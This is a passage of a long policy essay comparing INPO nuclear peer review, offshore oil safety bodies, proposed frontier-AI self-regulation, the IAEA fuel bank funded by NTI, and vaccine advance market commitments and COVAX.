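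The Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit that often criticises the industry, has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the companies it inspects fund it. Confidentiality makes this hard for outsiders to judge. It may also make plant staff more candid, because they know their answers won't be published.

### Peach Bottom

The limits of peer pressure became clear at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO began reporting pervasive safety problems there in December 1984. In January 1986 its president, Zack Pate, wrote to the utility's chairman that standards were "unacceptably low". Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group, says in its *Peach Bottom chronology* that INPO had counted 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance. INPO sent more inspectors and letters, but the problems continued.

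On 24 March 1987 the NRC received information that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the plant's one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours, as the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records. The other reactor was already off for refuelling. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* describes the sleeping as a deliberate practice that managers knew about and tolerated.

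The NRC's own documents suggest that the tip about the operators prompted the order, although the oil spill commission later attributed it to INPO's concerns. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) says the NRC acted after investigators had confirmed the reports about the operators. INPO had known for more than two years that the plant was badly run, but its warnings had not changed the company's behaviour. Neither had a mild penalty from the NRC, a $200,000 fine in June 1986 for a series of operator errors.

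INPO had much more influence once the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. INPO convened a panel of industry executives, who condemned the company's recovery plan, and several of the company's top managers lost their jobs in 1988. The NRC fined the company $1.25m, then the largest fine in the agency's history, and did not let the plant restart until April 1989. Other utilities learned far more about the consequences of ignoring INPO from the two-year shutdown than from the fine.

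Peer pressure sometimes worked without a federal order. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular problems. INPO keeps such cases confidential, so outsiders cannot compare how often persuasion worked with how often it failed.

### How much of the improvement was due to INPO

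James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the oil spill commission in 2010 that a typical American reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the 1980s to none. Over the same period, plant workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. Ellis also said that a typical reactor's output had risen from 63 per cent of its maximum in the 1980s to 91 per cent. The US Energy Information Administration's yearly averages for the 1980s are lower than his figure.

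| Year | Average share of maximum output |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 56% |
| 1985 | 58% |
| 1990 | 66% |
| 1995 | 77% |
| 2000 | 88% |
| 2010 | 91% |

Output hardly rose during INPO's first eight years. This may be partly because utilities had to shut down reactors to make changes the NRC required after Three Mile Island. INPO also had less authority before Peach Bottom. But the delay makes it hard to credit the later improvement to INPO's founding alone.

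Changes of ownership explain part of the later rise. From 1999, utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that sell power in competitive markets. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the concentration of reactors among fewer companies were associated with a 10 per cent increase in operating efficiency, mainly because reactors spent less time out of service. Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not deteriorate after the sales and improved on some measures. These changes came too late to explain the rise in the 1990s, since average output had already reached 78 per cent in 1998.

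Some of the improvement must have come from experience, and owners closed several troubled reactors in the 1990s, which raised the average for the rest. Camacho cites a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That result depends on the model's assumptions about how plants would have performed without INPO. Researchers cannot check these assumptions against American plants outside INPO, because every utility with a nuclear plant is a member. All of these utilities also faced the NRC's rules, which makes INPO's effect harder to isolate.

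Rees's interviews are better evidence of how INPO changed managers' behaviour than of how much safer the plants became. People who built or worked with an organisation may overrate it, and the book appeared before much of the rise in output.

A plant can also produce a lot of power while a dangerous fault develops. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over years while both the NRC and INPO were inspecting the plant. INPO probably made American plants safer, especially by improving training and spreading lessons from mistakes, but nobody has reliably separated its effect from those of other causes.

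### The world association and Fukushima

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, operators in many countries founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 to carry out similar reviews. According to WANO's *Our history*, the association has more than 120 members with over 430 reactors, and regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

An accident at one plant can hurt WANO's other members by turning opinion against nuclear power in many countries. But the members have no common regulator or insurer that requires them to belong. Some are private firms, and others belong to states that might resent foreign criticism. A poor WANO review therefore put much less pressure on a company than a poor INPO grade did.

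The Fukushima disaster in March 2011 exposed this weakness. A tsunami flooded a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), a WANO member, and cut the power that cooled its reactors. Three of them melted down. Tepco's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave could exceed 15 metres, far above the plant's defences, but the company had not raised the defences. Japan's parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the company, the government and the regulators. Peers who mainly reviewed daily operations were poorly placed to correct a decision about the plant's design, and they had no strong regulator to support them.

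In October 2011 WANO's members agreed to review every plant at least once every four years and new plants before they started up. They also extended the reviews to preparations for severe accidents and some aspects of design. Japan replaced its regulator in 2012, and its utilities founded a new safety institute modelled on INPO. If a company refuses to fix the problems that a review finds, WANO still depends on national governments to compel it.

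### What the model needs

INPO had unusually favourable conditions. Its members were few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room, and an accident at any plant threatened them all. If a plant's peers failed to get it to change, the regulator could close it. Most utilities in 1979 also had a monopoly in their own region, so they could show an inspector how they ran a reactor without helping a rival take their customers.

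New companies are now testing some of these conditions. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a US government programme to start advanced reactors quickly had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics, one of the others, said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Several of the companies have never built a reactor and may see INPO as another layer of rules. Insurers could change the companies' minds, since they use INPO's standards to decide which reactors to cover and at what price.

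The NRC plans to inspect plants less, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. Nieh calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But INPO was able to be intrusive partly because utilities feared the NRC, so reducing NRC inspections may also make INPO less effective.

### The copy in offshore oil

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. The oil spill commission recommended that oil companies create a safety institute like INPO to supplement regulation. The companies had the money to fund one, and the government could make membership a condition of drilling in federal waters.

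The commission also saw obstacles. There were many more companies of very different sizes, their rigs moved, and they used a greater variety of technology, which they wanted to hide from competitors. They also feared that cooperating might expose them to claims under competition law.

Above all, the commission wanted the institute to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby. API wrote many of the industry's safety standards, and one industry representative told the commission that these increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". API had also spent years resisting a rule that would have required every company to have a full safety management system. API nevertheless set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation.

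The National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* repeated the call for an independent body in 2016 and suggested separating the Center from API. By then the Center had 14 operators, 6 drilling contractors and 10 suppliers as members. Its director replied that the Center had already carried out several of the report's recommendations and shared its work with non-members, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016).

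The Center accredits the firms that audit the safety systems federal rules now require. World Oil (2022) reported that its members accounted for about 75 per cent of the hours worked offshore. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore safety, credits the Center with strengthening companies' safety systems but says it has not gathered all the data needed to assess the industry's performance. The companies adopted INPO's auditing and exchange of lessons, but left this work to the Center, whose parent organization lobbies for them.

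### Proposals for AI

Some researchers and executives want the companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier AI, to follow the nuclear industry's example. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), Bhardwaj argues that these firms are also hostages of one another and should regulate themselves before an accident destroys their credibility. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from nuclear power and aviation and concludes that voluntary schemes could make use of the firms' expertise. It makes recommendations to both regulators and the industry.

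In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies modeled the body on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but decided to go ahead without it after a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

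The choice of FINRA makes the lack of oversight matter more. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies have not said how their body would enforce its rules, and a developer could apparently choose not to join. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the idea.

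Frontier AI meets the first of INPO's conditions, because only a few companies build the leading models, but it is doubtful whether it meets the others. An accident might discredit the whole industry, but it might also send one company's customers to its competitors. No American agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars also study the NRC's powers as a possible blueprint, so an AI version of INPO without a regulator like the NRC would copy only half of the nuclear arrangement.

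Competition may be the hardest obstacle. A visiting engineer from a rival AI company could learn how a model works while checking whether it is safe. Independent auditors, which AI companies have promised governments they will hire, would reduce this problem, but they would not spread lessons between companies as INPO's borrowed inspectors do. Inspection would also be harder because AI researchers still disagree about how to show that a powerful model is safe, while nuclear engineers broadly agree on what a well-run reactor looks like.

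Insurance could supply some of the missing pressure. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes civilian nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI because both could cause a catastrophe and both need liability rules set in advance. A law like the Price-Anderson Act could require every major AI developer to help pay for a disaster caused by any of them, which would give each a financial reason to watch the others. But insurers can use decades of operating records to set nuclear premiums, while they have no comparable record for an AI catastrophe. The Price-Anderson Act also limits what operators must pay, so copying that limit could leave the public to bear the largest losses.

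## A nuclear fuel reserve started by a charity

A country can use the equipment that enriches uranium for reactor fuel to make material for a bomb. In 2006 an American non-profit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), offered $50m towards a fuel reserve that would give countries less reason to build enrichment plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, finished stocking the reserve in Kazakhstan in 2019.

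### Why a secure fuel supply might limit the spread of weapons

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Most power reactors need low-enriched uranium, in which the share is 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent. Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and a plant needs only fairly small modifications to do the rest, as Harvey explains in *From Theory to Reality*. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, lets them enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. Inspectors would probably notice a plant making weapons material, but a government could expel them. In 2009 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, warned that a growing number of countries could build weapons within months if they felt less secure, according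 to Horner and Meier's *Talks on Fuel Bank Stalled at IAEA*.

Most countries with reactors buy their enriched uranium abroad. A government that fears a supplier will cut it off for political reasons can argue for building its own enrichment plant. Cost alone rarely justifies one. Rajaraman points out in *Despite qualms, fuel banks hold promise* that one plant can produce enough fuel for a dozen reactors, while most countries likely to rely on a reserve need only one or two. With a guaranteed supply, a country that only wanted electricity would have little reason to enrich uranium itself.

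President Eisenhower proposed an international store of nuclear material in 1953. ElBaradei called for a new approach to enrichment in 2003, and Rauf (2015), a former IAEA official, counts about twelve proposals over the next four years. In 2004 President George W. Bush suggested guaranteeing fuel to countries that renounced enrichment, but many potential customers resented the idea.

### The offer and who paid

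The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) was led by the former US senator Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner. The investor Warren Buffett financed its offer, although he called the creation of a reserve "inherently a governmental responsibility" (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2006). NTI would pay if, within two years, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved the reserve and governments contributed another $100m in money or uranium. It let the IAEA and its member states decide the reserve's location and the rules of access.

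The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *IAEA LEU Bank Donors* lists these contributions:

| Donor | Pledged | Received |
|---|---|---|
| NTI | $50m | $50m |
| United States | $49.54m | $49.54m |
| European Union | up to €24.4m | €22.8m |
| Kuwait | $10m | $10m |
| United Arab Emirates | $10m | $10m |
| Norway | $5m | $5m |
| Kazakhstan | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| World Nuclear Transport Institute | €10,000 | €10,000 |

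The last of these, a trade body for companies that transport nuclear materials, was the only industry contributor. Companies otherwise took part as paid suppliers. They had little reason to subsidise a public stock of the product they sold, though a small reserve for emergencies did not threaten their sales.

### How the conditional pledge worked

In January 2010 the IAEA's staff estimated that $150m would buy and deliver 60 to 80 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill a typical reactor for the first time, according to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. At $2m a tonne, which is consistent with that estimate, NTI's $50m would have bought 25 tonnes, less than the 30 or so needed to refuel a large reactor. The American contribution was no larger, so no donor was paying enough to create a useful reserve alone. Each needed some confidence that the others would pay, as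 in an assurance problem. Governments could also be tempted to free ride, since every country benefits if fewer countries can make weapons material.

Under the conditions, NTI would keep its $50m for other work if governments gave too little or the IAEA refused, so it would not pay for a reserve too small to use. If both conditions were met, its money would help fund a reserve three times the size it could afford alone.

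The offer could make a government's contribution worth much more than its face value. The table shows what a $10m contribution adds at $2m a tonne, assuming the IAEA approves the reserve and spends all the money it receives.

| Pledged by other governments | Reserve without the $10m | Reserve with the $10m | Uranium added |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| $60m | 30 tonnes | 35 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
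| $90m | 45 tonnes | 75 tonnes | 30 tonnes |
| $100m | 75 tonnes | 80 tonnes | 5 tonnes |

In the third row, the $10m completes the $100m and releases NTI's $50m. Kuwait was in nearly this position in March 2009. According to figures in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI/IAEA Fuel Bank Hits $100 Million Milestone*, other governments had promised about $97m before Kuwait added its $10m. The total would have fallen back below $100m if the United States, the European Union or the Emirates had then withdrawn, but not if Norway had.

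Early donors had a weaker incentive. The United States allocated its money in December 2007, before it could be sure that enough others would follow. This did not release NTI's money, but it halved the amount still to be raised.

A deadline matters because each government would rather wait for another to complete the total. If the offer never expires, a government loses little by waiting. But if waiting a year creates a one-in-five chance that NTI withdraws its $50m, the expected loss is a fifth of the 25 tonnes that money would buy. That is 5 tonnes, as much as a $10m contribution buys directly.

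This only works if governments believe the deadline, and NTI extended it three times. The original date was September 2008. NucNet's *UAE pledges USD 10 million for international fuel bank initiative* records the first extension, to September 2009, and NTI later agreed to two more of a year each. Governments may have concluded that NTI would always wait. But cancelling the offer after most of the money had arrived would have wasted the progress made.

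The deadline still helped supporters argue for a decision. In September 2010 the US energy secretary, Steven Chu, warned that the money would be at risk without a decision soon. In Horner's *Countries Aim for Fuel Bank Endorsement*, NTI's Corey Hinderstein declined to say whether the latest extension would be the last. An American official gave a different reason for pressing ahead, saying it had become pointless to wait for all the board's members to agree.

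### Whether countries would lose the right to enrich

Raising the money took two and a half years, and the IAEA's 35-member board did not approve the reserve until December 2010. Developing countries feared that accepting guaranteed fuel would lead to pressure to give up enrichment. At a board meeting in June 2009, they refused to support anything that could "endanger their inalienable and sovereign right" to make their own fuel, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Enthusiasm for Nuclear Fuel Bank Runs on Empty* (2009).

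ElBaradei had given them some reason to worry. According to the IAEA, he described the reserve as a first step, after which countries would place all new enrichment plants under multilateral control, and eventually all existing ones. Countries that already had plants would also have had to give up sole control of them, but only at the last stage.

Supporters responded by guaranteeing in the plan that a country could receive fuel without giving up its right to enrich. Even a country with its own enrichment plant could qualify. This made the reserve more acceptable but less effective at limiting the spread of enrichment. Harvey defends the compromise, arguing that strict conditions would have put off the countries the reserve was meant to attract.

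In the final vote, 28 countries supported the plan, six abstained and none opposed it. A year earlier, eight had voted against a similar reserve that Russia offered to host and pay for. Supporters consulted more widely before the second vote but did not win over any of the eight. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the board. India and Kenya, which had abstained in the earlier vote, voted in favour.

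Some suspicion remained after the vote. Ta (2012), a Vietnamese scholar, had mistakenly believed that customers must renounce enrichment, and found that most people at seminars on the subject in developing countries believed it too. Ta accepted the correction but still doubted that the IAEA could stay independent if powerful suppliers later wanted different rules. In 2009 the United States had signed a nuclear agreement in which the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment, and many in Washington wanted to make this the standard for other countries.

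### From approval to a stocked warehouse

Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, offered to host the reserve at its Ulba Metallurgical Plant. Negotiations took almost three and a half years, and Rauf blames both sides' inexperience and the IAEA's demands. During the talks, Nunn complained publicly that the project had stalled. The two sides signed an agreement in August 2015. Kazakhstan leases the building to the IAEA for one euro a year and is responsible for security, while the IAEA owns the uranium.

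Some supplier governments also wanted a say over where the IAEA could send the uranium they supplied. Such a veto would have restored the political risk that the reserve exists to remove, and the IAEA's staff objected. Rauf also complained that the staff had not given the board detailed financial and purchasing plans, and that neither the board nor the donors had insisted on seeing them. NTI's conditions covered the money and the board's approval, but not how the IAEA would account for its spending.

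The IAEA bought the uranium from two companies, France's Orano and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom. Orano's shipment travelled by truck, ship and train for more than four weeks and arrived in October 2019 (Jawerth, *Fully Stocked and Operational*). Kazatomprom's arrived in December and completed the planned 90 tonnes. A Russian plant had enriched Kazatomprom's uranium, and Orano's crossed Russia by rail. The IAEA also has a transit agreement with China. Because Kazakhstan has no ocean port, deliveries from the reserve will usually need the cooperation of Russia or China.

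A country can buy from the reserve only if its supply has failed and it cannot get uranium on the market or through another government. It must have accepted IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities. The IAEA must also have found no diversion of declared material and have no unresolved concerns about the country's compliance. The country pays the full cost of refilling the reserve. The IAEA's director general decides whether a request meets these rules.

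### Whether it changed any country's plans

No country has clearly given up enrichment because of the reserve. The Emirates helped to pay for it, but they renounced enrichment in 2009, before the board had approved the reserve, in return for nuclear cooperation with the United States. Their support is better explained as a selection effect, in which a country that had already chosen to import its fuel supported a scheme that made importing safer.

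Saudi Arabia has continued to seek its own enrichment plant. INSS's *The Proposal for a Regional Nuclear Fuel Bank in Saudi Arabia* reports that the Saudis say they need it to fuel their planned reactors, an argument the reserve should have weakened. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that a Saudi prince has also cited the right to enrich under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the crown prince has warned that the kingdom would seek a bomb if Iran got one. Guaranteed fuel does not address that motive. Iran, whose enrichment most worried the reserve's supporters, could not use the reserve while the IAEA had unresolved doubts about its nuclear programme.

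Nunn answers in BuzzFeed News' *The World's First Uranium Bank Is Getting Ready For Withdrawals* that the reserve removes a pretext for enriching uranium. A government that refuses guaranteed fuel may find it harder to convince others that it only wants electricity. This is a smaller benefit than changing the government's mind, and the Saudi case suggests that governments still use this pretext.

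Critics also say the reserve is too small. Its 90 tonnes can refuel one large reactor three times, while Rauf estimated that the market supplied more than 380 such reloads a year. A crisis that cut off several countries' fuel supplies would soon exhaust the reserve. Defenders reply that it is meant for isolated political disputes, and that three reloads could keep a country's only reactor running for about three years while the country found another supplier.

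A further weakness, harder to answer, is that the reserve's uranium is in a chemical form no reactor can use until a manufacturer turns it into fuel rods of the right design. Trend noted that few countries can make such rods and that none had guaranteed to make them for the reserve's customers. A supplier could therefore still block a country's fuel at the manufacturing stage.

Some guaranteed fuel would probably have existed without NTI. Russia had stocked its reserve in Siberia with 120 tonnes of uranium by December 2010, nine years before the IAEA's own reserve was full, and the IAEA valued the Russian stock at roughly $250m. NTI helped create a stock that the IAEA owns outright and keeps outside the main supplier countries. This matters most to a country that fears Russia might break its promise to release uranium.

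### The reserve in 2026

No country is publicly known to have drawn on the reserve. The plant's operator said that nobody had asked for fuel since it opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The lack of requests does not show whether the reserve is useful. Supporters intended it for rare emergencies, and it may make countries feel safer importing fuel even if they never draw on it, but there would also be no requests if it had influenced nobody.

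IAEA reviewers inspected the site in September 2025 and were satisfied with how it was working, according to the Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025). Donations should cover its costs until 2036. The agreement with Kazakhstan took effect on 31 January 2017, and its ten-year term is nearly over. Interfax's *Kazakhstan, IAEA sign roadmap for long-term nuclear cooperation through 2036* (2026) reports that the two sides signed a plan in May 2026 for wider nuclear cooperation until 2036. This suggests that they expect to keep working together.

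The IAEA's own finances are less secure. In June 2026 it had only enough cash to operate until mid-August, and the European Union expressed alarm about this in *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The reserve has separate funding, but the IAEA still needs inspectors to judge whether a country qualifies for fuel.

### What the charity could and could not do

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) could commit $50m without asking a legislature, and it could leave the offer open while governments argued. It had no uranium to sell and no reactors to supply, so it was harder to suspect of seeking customers or leverage. According to NTI's *A "Breakthrough" in Global Cooperation to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, Nunn said when the board approved the reserve that a non-governmental organisation with flexible funding can sometimes be "a catalyst for government action". The timing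 supports this, since five government donors reached the $100m target within two and a half years of the offer. But Bush and ElBaradei already favoured guaranteed fuel supplies, so some of that money might have come without NTI.

Governments provided about two-thirds of the funds, and only they had the authority to approve the reserve, host it, let uranium cross their territory and accept inspections. NTI could withhold its money if they refused, but it could not make them act sooner.

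It also depended on a donor willing to set aside a large sum for more than four years without knowing whether the project would happen. Few private funders work on nuclear risk, and the MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest, withdrew from the field in the early 2020s. Governments could easily afford another $50m, but they may find it harder to replace the independent specialists whom private donors support, who can keep pressing for a project like this after officials have moved on.

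## Paying for vaccines and sharing them

The Nuclear Threat Initiative offered money on condition that governments also paid. In an advance market commitment, donors instead promise to pay companies extra for a vaccine that poor countries need, but only if a company supplies one that meets set standards at a capped price. Five governments and the Gates Foundation, a private charity, made the first such commitment in 2007, for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis.

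Gavi supervised the scheme. It is a public-private partnership founded in 2000 to buy vaccines for the world's poorest countries, and its board includes governments, vaccine makers, UN agencies, the Gates Foundation and civil society groups.

### Why firms invest too little

Vaccines for poor countries earn companies little because the buyers have little to spend and people can free ride on their neighbours' vaccinations. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes a further problem, called hold-up, in which buyers can press a company to lower its price once it has paid for research and a factory.

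Suppose a factory costs $300m and makes 300 million doses over its lifetime, and each dose costs another $1.50 in labour and materials. The company needs $2.50 a dose to break even. But once it has built the factory, it would rather sell at $1.60 than close, so a large buyer can push the price below $2.50. A company that expects this will build a smaller factory or none.

A company that develops a vaccine against a possible pandemic also risks never having any customers. If the vaccine costs $1bn to develop and has a one-in-twenty chance of being useful, the company would have to earn $20bn above its production costs if an outbreak comes to break even on average. Few governments would tolerate such profits in an emergency.

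Donors can pay for research in advance, which economists call push funding, but then they have to guess which projects will succeed. They can instead promise to pay for results, which economists call pull funding. Donors then pay nothing if every project fails, but companies must find the money to begin.

### How the pneumococcal commitment worked

Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments in 2004, mainly to encourage research on diseases such as malaria. The donors chose an easier target for their pilot, pneumococcal vaccines. Versions suited to poor countries were already in late-stage trials, so the main task was to get companies to build enough manufacturing capacity.

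Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5bn. Italy gave the most, $635m, and the foundation gave $50m. The World Bank managed the money and agreed to pay on schedule even if a donor defaulted. This made the promise credible, which mattered to companies deciding whether to build factories that would operate for many years.

From 2009, companies could compete for ten-year contracts to supply vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi and the receiving countries paid this price. For the first doses a company sold, the donors' fund added another $3.50, so the company received $7 a dose. The World Health Organization (WHO) checked the vaccines' quality, and the UN children's agency UNICEF handled the purchasing.

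Gavi expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised *X* million doses a year could therefore claim *X*/200 of the $1.5bn. In 2010 the drug companies GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to 15 per cent of the fund, or $225m. The table shows what each company would earn if it delivered the full amount every year and the price stayed at $3.50.

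| Period | Doses | Paid by Gavi and countries | Top-up | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 30m | $105m | $105m | $210m |
| Year 2 | 30m | $105m | $105m | $210m |
| Year 3 | 30m | $105m | $15m | $120m |
| Years 4 to 10 | 210m | $735m | $0 | $735m |
| Total | 300m | $1,050m | $225m | $1,275m |

The company would receive an average of $4.25 a dose, with a third of the money coming in the first two years, when it still had a factory to pay for. In return, it had to keep selling at the capped price for years after the top-up ran out.

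If donors had offered the top-up without linking it to capacity, a sole supplier could have collected the whole fund with a small factory. This would have taken about 14 years at 30 million doses a year and about 7 years at 60 million, so a bigger factory would have earned the same total sooner. Under the pilot's rule, a company that doubled its promised annual supply from 30 million to 60 million doses also doubled its share of the fund, from $225m to $450m.

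### How much difference it made

Kremer and colleagues report that more than 150 million children received the vaccine, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. By 2018 nearly half of the target children in the countries Gavi supports had received all their doses, a higher share than in the rest of the world.

The three economists, who helped to design the scheme, acknowledge that it has no valid comparison group, so nobody knows when poor countries would have received the vaccine, or at what price, without the commitment. The best substitute they found was the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought that vaccine over a similar period without an advance market commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. If both had caught up at the slower rate, 67 million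 fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

Comparing two vaccines cannot isolate the commitment's effect. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), an evaluation for Gavi, concludes that the commitment helped but that the results could not be attributed to it alone. It notes that earlier campaigns had already persuaded many governments that pneumococcal disease was a serious problem. By March 2015, Gavi had also spent $1.18bn of its other money on the vaccine, more than the $851m from the commitment.

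The evidence about companies' decisions was better. GSK and Pfizer had already planned some new capacity, but each expanded further in response to the commitment and its contracts. The new vaccines reached Gavi's countries one year after they reached rich countries, compared with nine years for an earlier pneumococcal vaccine. But the commitment did little to speed up research, since both companies had almost finished developing their products before they could benefit from it. The pilot therefore provides little evidence on whether a promise of future sales can lead companies to develop a vaccine that doesn't yet exist.

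Kremer and colleagues argue that the commitment was worthwhile even if there was only a small chance that it sped up vaccination. At the programme's initial prices, the vaccine prevented the loss of a year of healthy life for only $83. This is a strong argument for buying the vaccine, but a weaker one for buying it through the commitment. Donors could have given Gavi the same $1.5bn to buy doses under ordinary contracts, so the case for the commitment depends on how many more children it reached than those contracts would have.

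### The argument over the price

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, campaigned for GSK and Pfizer to cut the price of the three doses each child needs from $10.50 to $5. Critics argued that the existing price of $3.50 a dose was well above what it cost to make, and that both companies already earned large sums from the vaccine in rich countries.

Kremer and colleagues reply that donors had to offer enough for companies to take part, which could be much more than the cost of production. A company also has to pay for its factory and may fear that richer customers will demand the same discount. American public health authorities were paying $137 a dose in 2019, and poorer countries in the Americas that bought through a regional fund paid at least $12.

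Offering too little also does more harm than offering too much. At $2 a dose, donors would have saved $4.50 per child, but if the companies had refused, children would have gone without a vaccine worth far more than that. The economists calculated that $3.50 was the better offer if companies were even 4 per cent likely to refuse $2. The exact percentage depends on how donors would otherwise have used the savings.

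The reply justifies some margin for safety, but the economists concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have accepted a lower price. Both continued to supply the vaccine after the price fell to $2.90. In 2019 a third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified for the scheme with a vaccine it reportedly planned to sell for $2.

Gavi had held back part of the fund to attract a competitor like the Serum Institute. Boston Consulting Group found that this led GSK and Pfizer to expand production less than they might have, and shortages in 2012 and 2013 delayed the vaccine's introduction in some countries. Some children therefore waited longer for the vaccine so that others could have a cheaper one later. The Serum Institute had also received push funding, so the reserved money was not the only reason it entered the market.

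### COVAX and the competition for doses

GSK and Pfizer could supply poor countries without turning away richer ones, but in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic there weren't enough vaccine doses for everyone. Gavi, the WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, launched COVAX in April 2020 to pool countries' purchases and share the doses fairly. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries.

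Pooling orders reduced the risk of ending up without a working vaccine, because nobody yet knew which candidates would succeed. If each of ten candidates independently had a one-in-five chance of working, a country that ordered two of them would have a 36 per cent chance of getting a vaccine that worked, while a pool that ordered all ten would have an 89 per cent chance. But a rich country could afford to order many candidates by itself, without having to share.

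Most rich countries signed their own contracts, including many that also joined COVAX. Anthony So and Joshua Woo of Johns Hopkins University counted 7.48 billion doses that governments had reserved by mid-November 2020. Rich countries, with 14 per cent of the world's people, had reserved 51 per cent of them. Each government was protecting its own voters, but their combined orders meant that COVAX had to wait longer for doses.

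COVAX also got its money late. By the end of 2020 it had raised about $2.4bn for the poorer countries, while the United States alone had committed more than $10bn to vaccine companies. Gavi could not place large, binding orders with money that donors had not yet promised, and by the time more money arrived, manufacturers had already sold much of their early output.

COVAX had planned to get many of its first doses from the Serum Institute, which was making AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. In March 2021, as infections surged, the Indian government halted most exports, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until late November. The United States and the European Union also restricted exports. COVAX's contracts with companies gave it no power to stop governments from doing this.

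COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little over 900 million. Many were surplus doses donated by rich countries, and some arrived too close to expiry to use. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly for this reason.

Although COVAX missed its target, it had delivered nearly two billion doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023, including about three-quarters of all the doses that low-income countries received. Gavi, which helped to run COVAX, used a model to estimate that the scheme prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in the poorer countries. Without COVAX, most of these countries would have had to rely on donations or bid against richer buyers. It gave them a buyer with some influence, but too late to protect many people in the deadliest months.

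### What CEPI paid for

CEPI's founders were the governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust (a medical research charity) and the World Economic Forum. They launched it in 2017, after an Ebola epidemic had killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. Years before the epidemic, researchers had tested a promising Ebola vaccine in monkeys, but no company had finished developing it because the market looked too small. CEPI provides push funding for vaccines like this one.

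During the pandemic CEPI put well over $1bn into COVID-19 vaccines, including up to $388m for the American company Novavax. It paid for trials and manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. In return, it asked companies to offer COVAX a share of the doses at affordable prices. In June 2020 CEPI and Gavi agreed to pay AstraZeneca $750m towards making and supplying 300 million doses.

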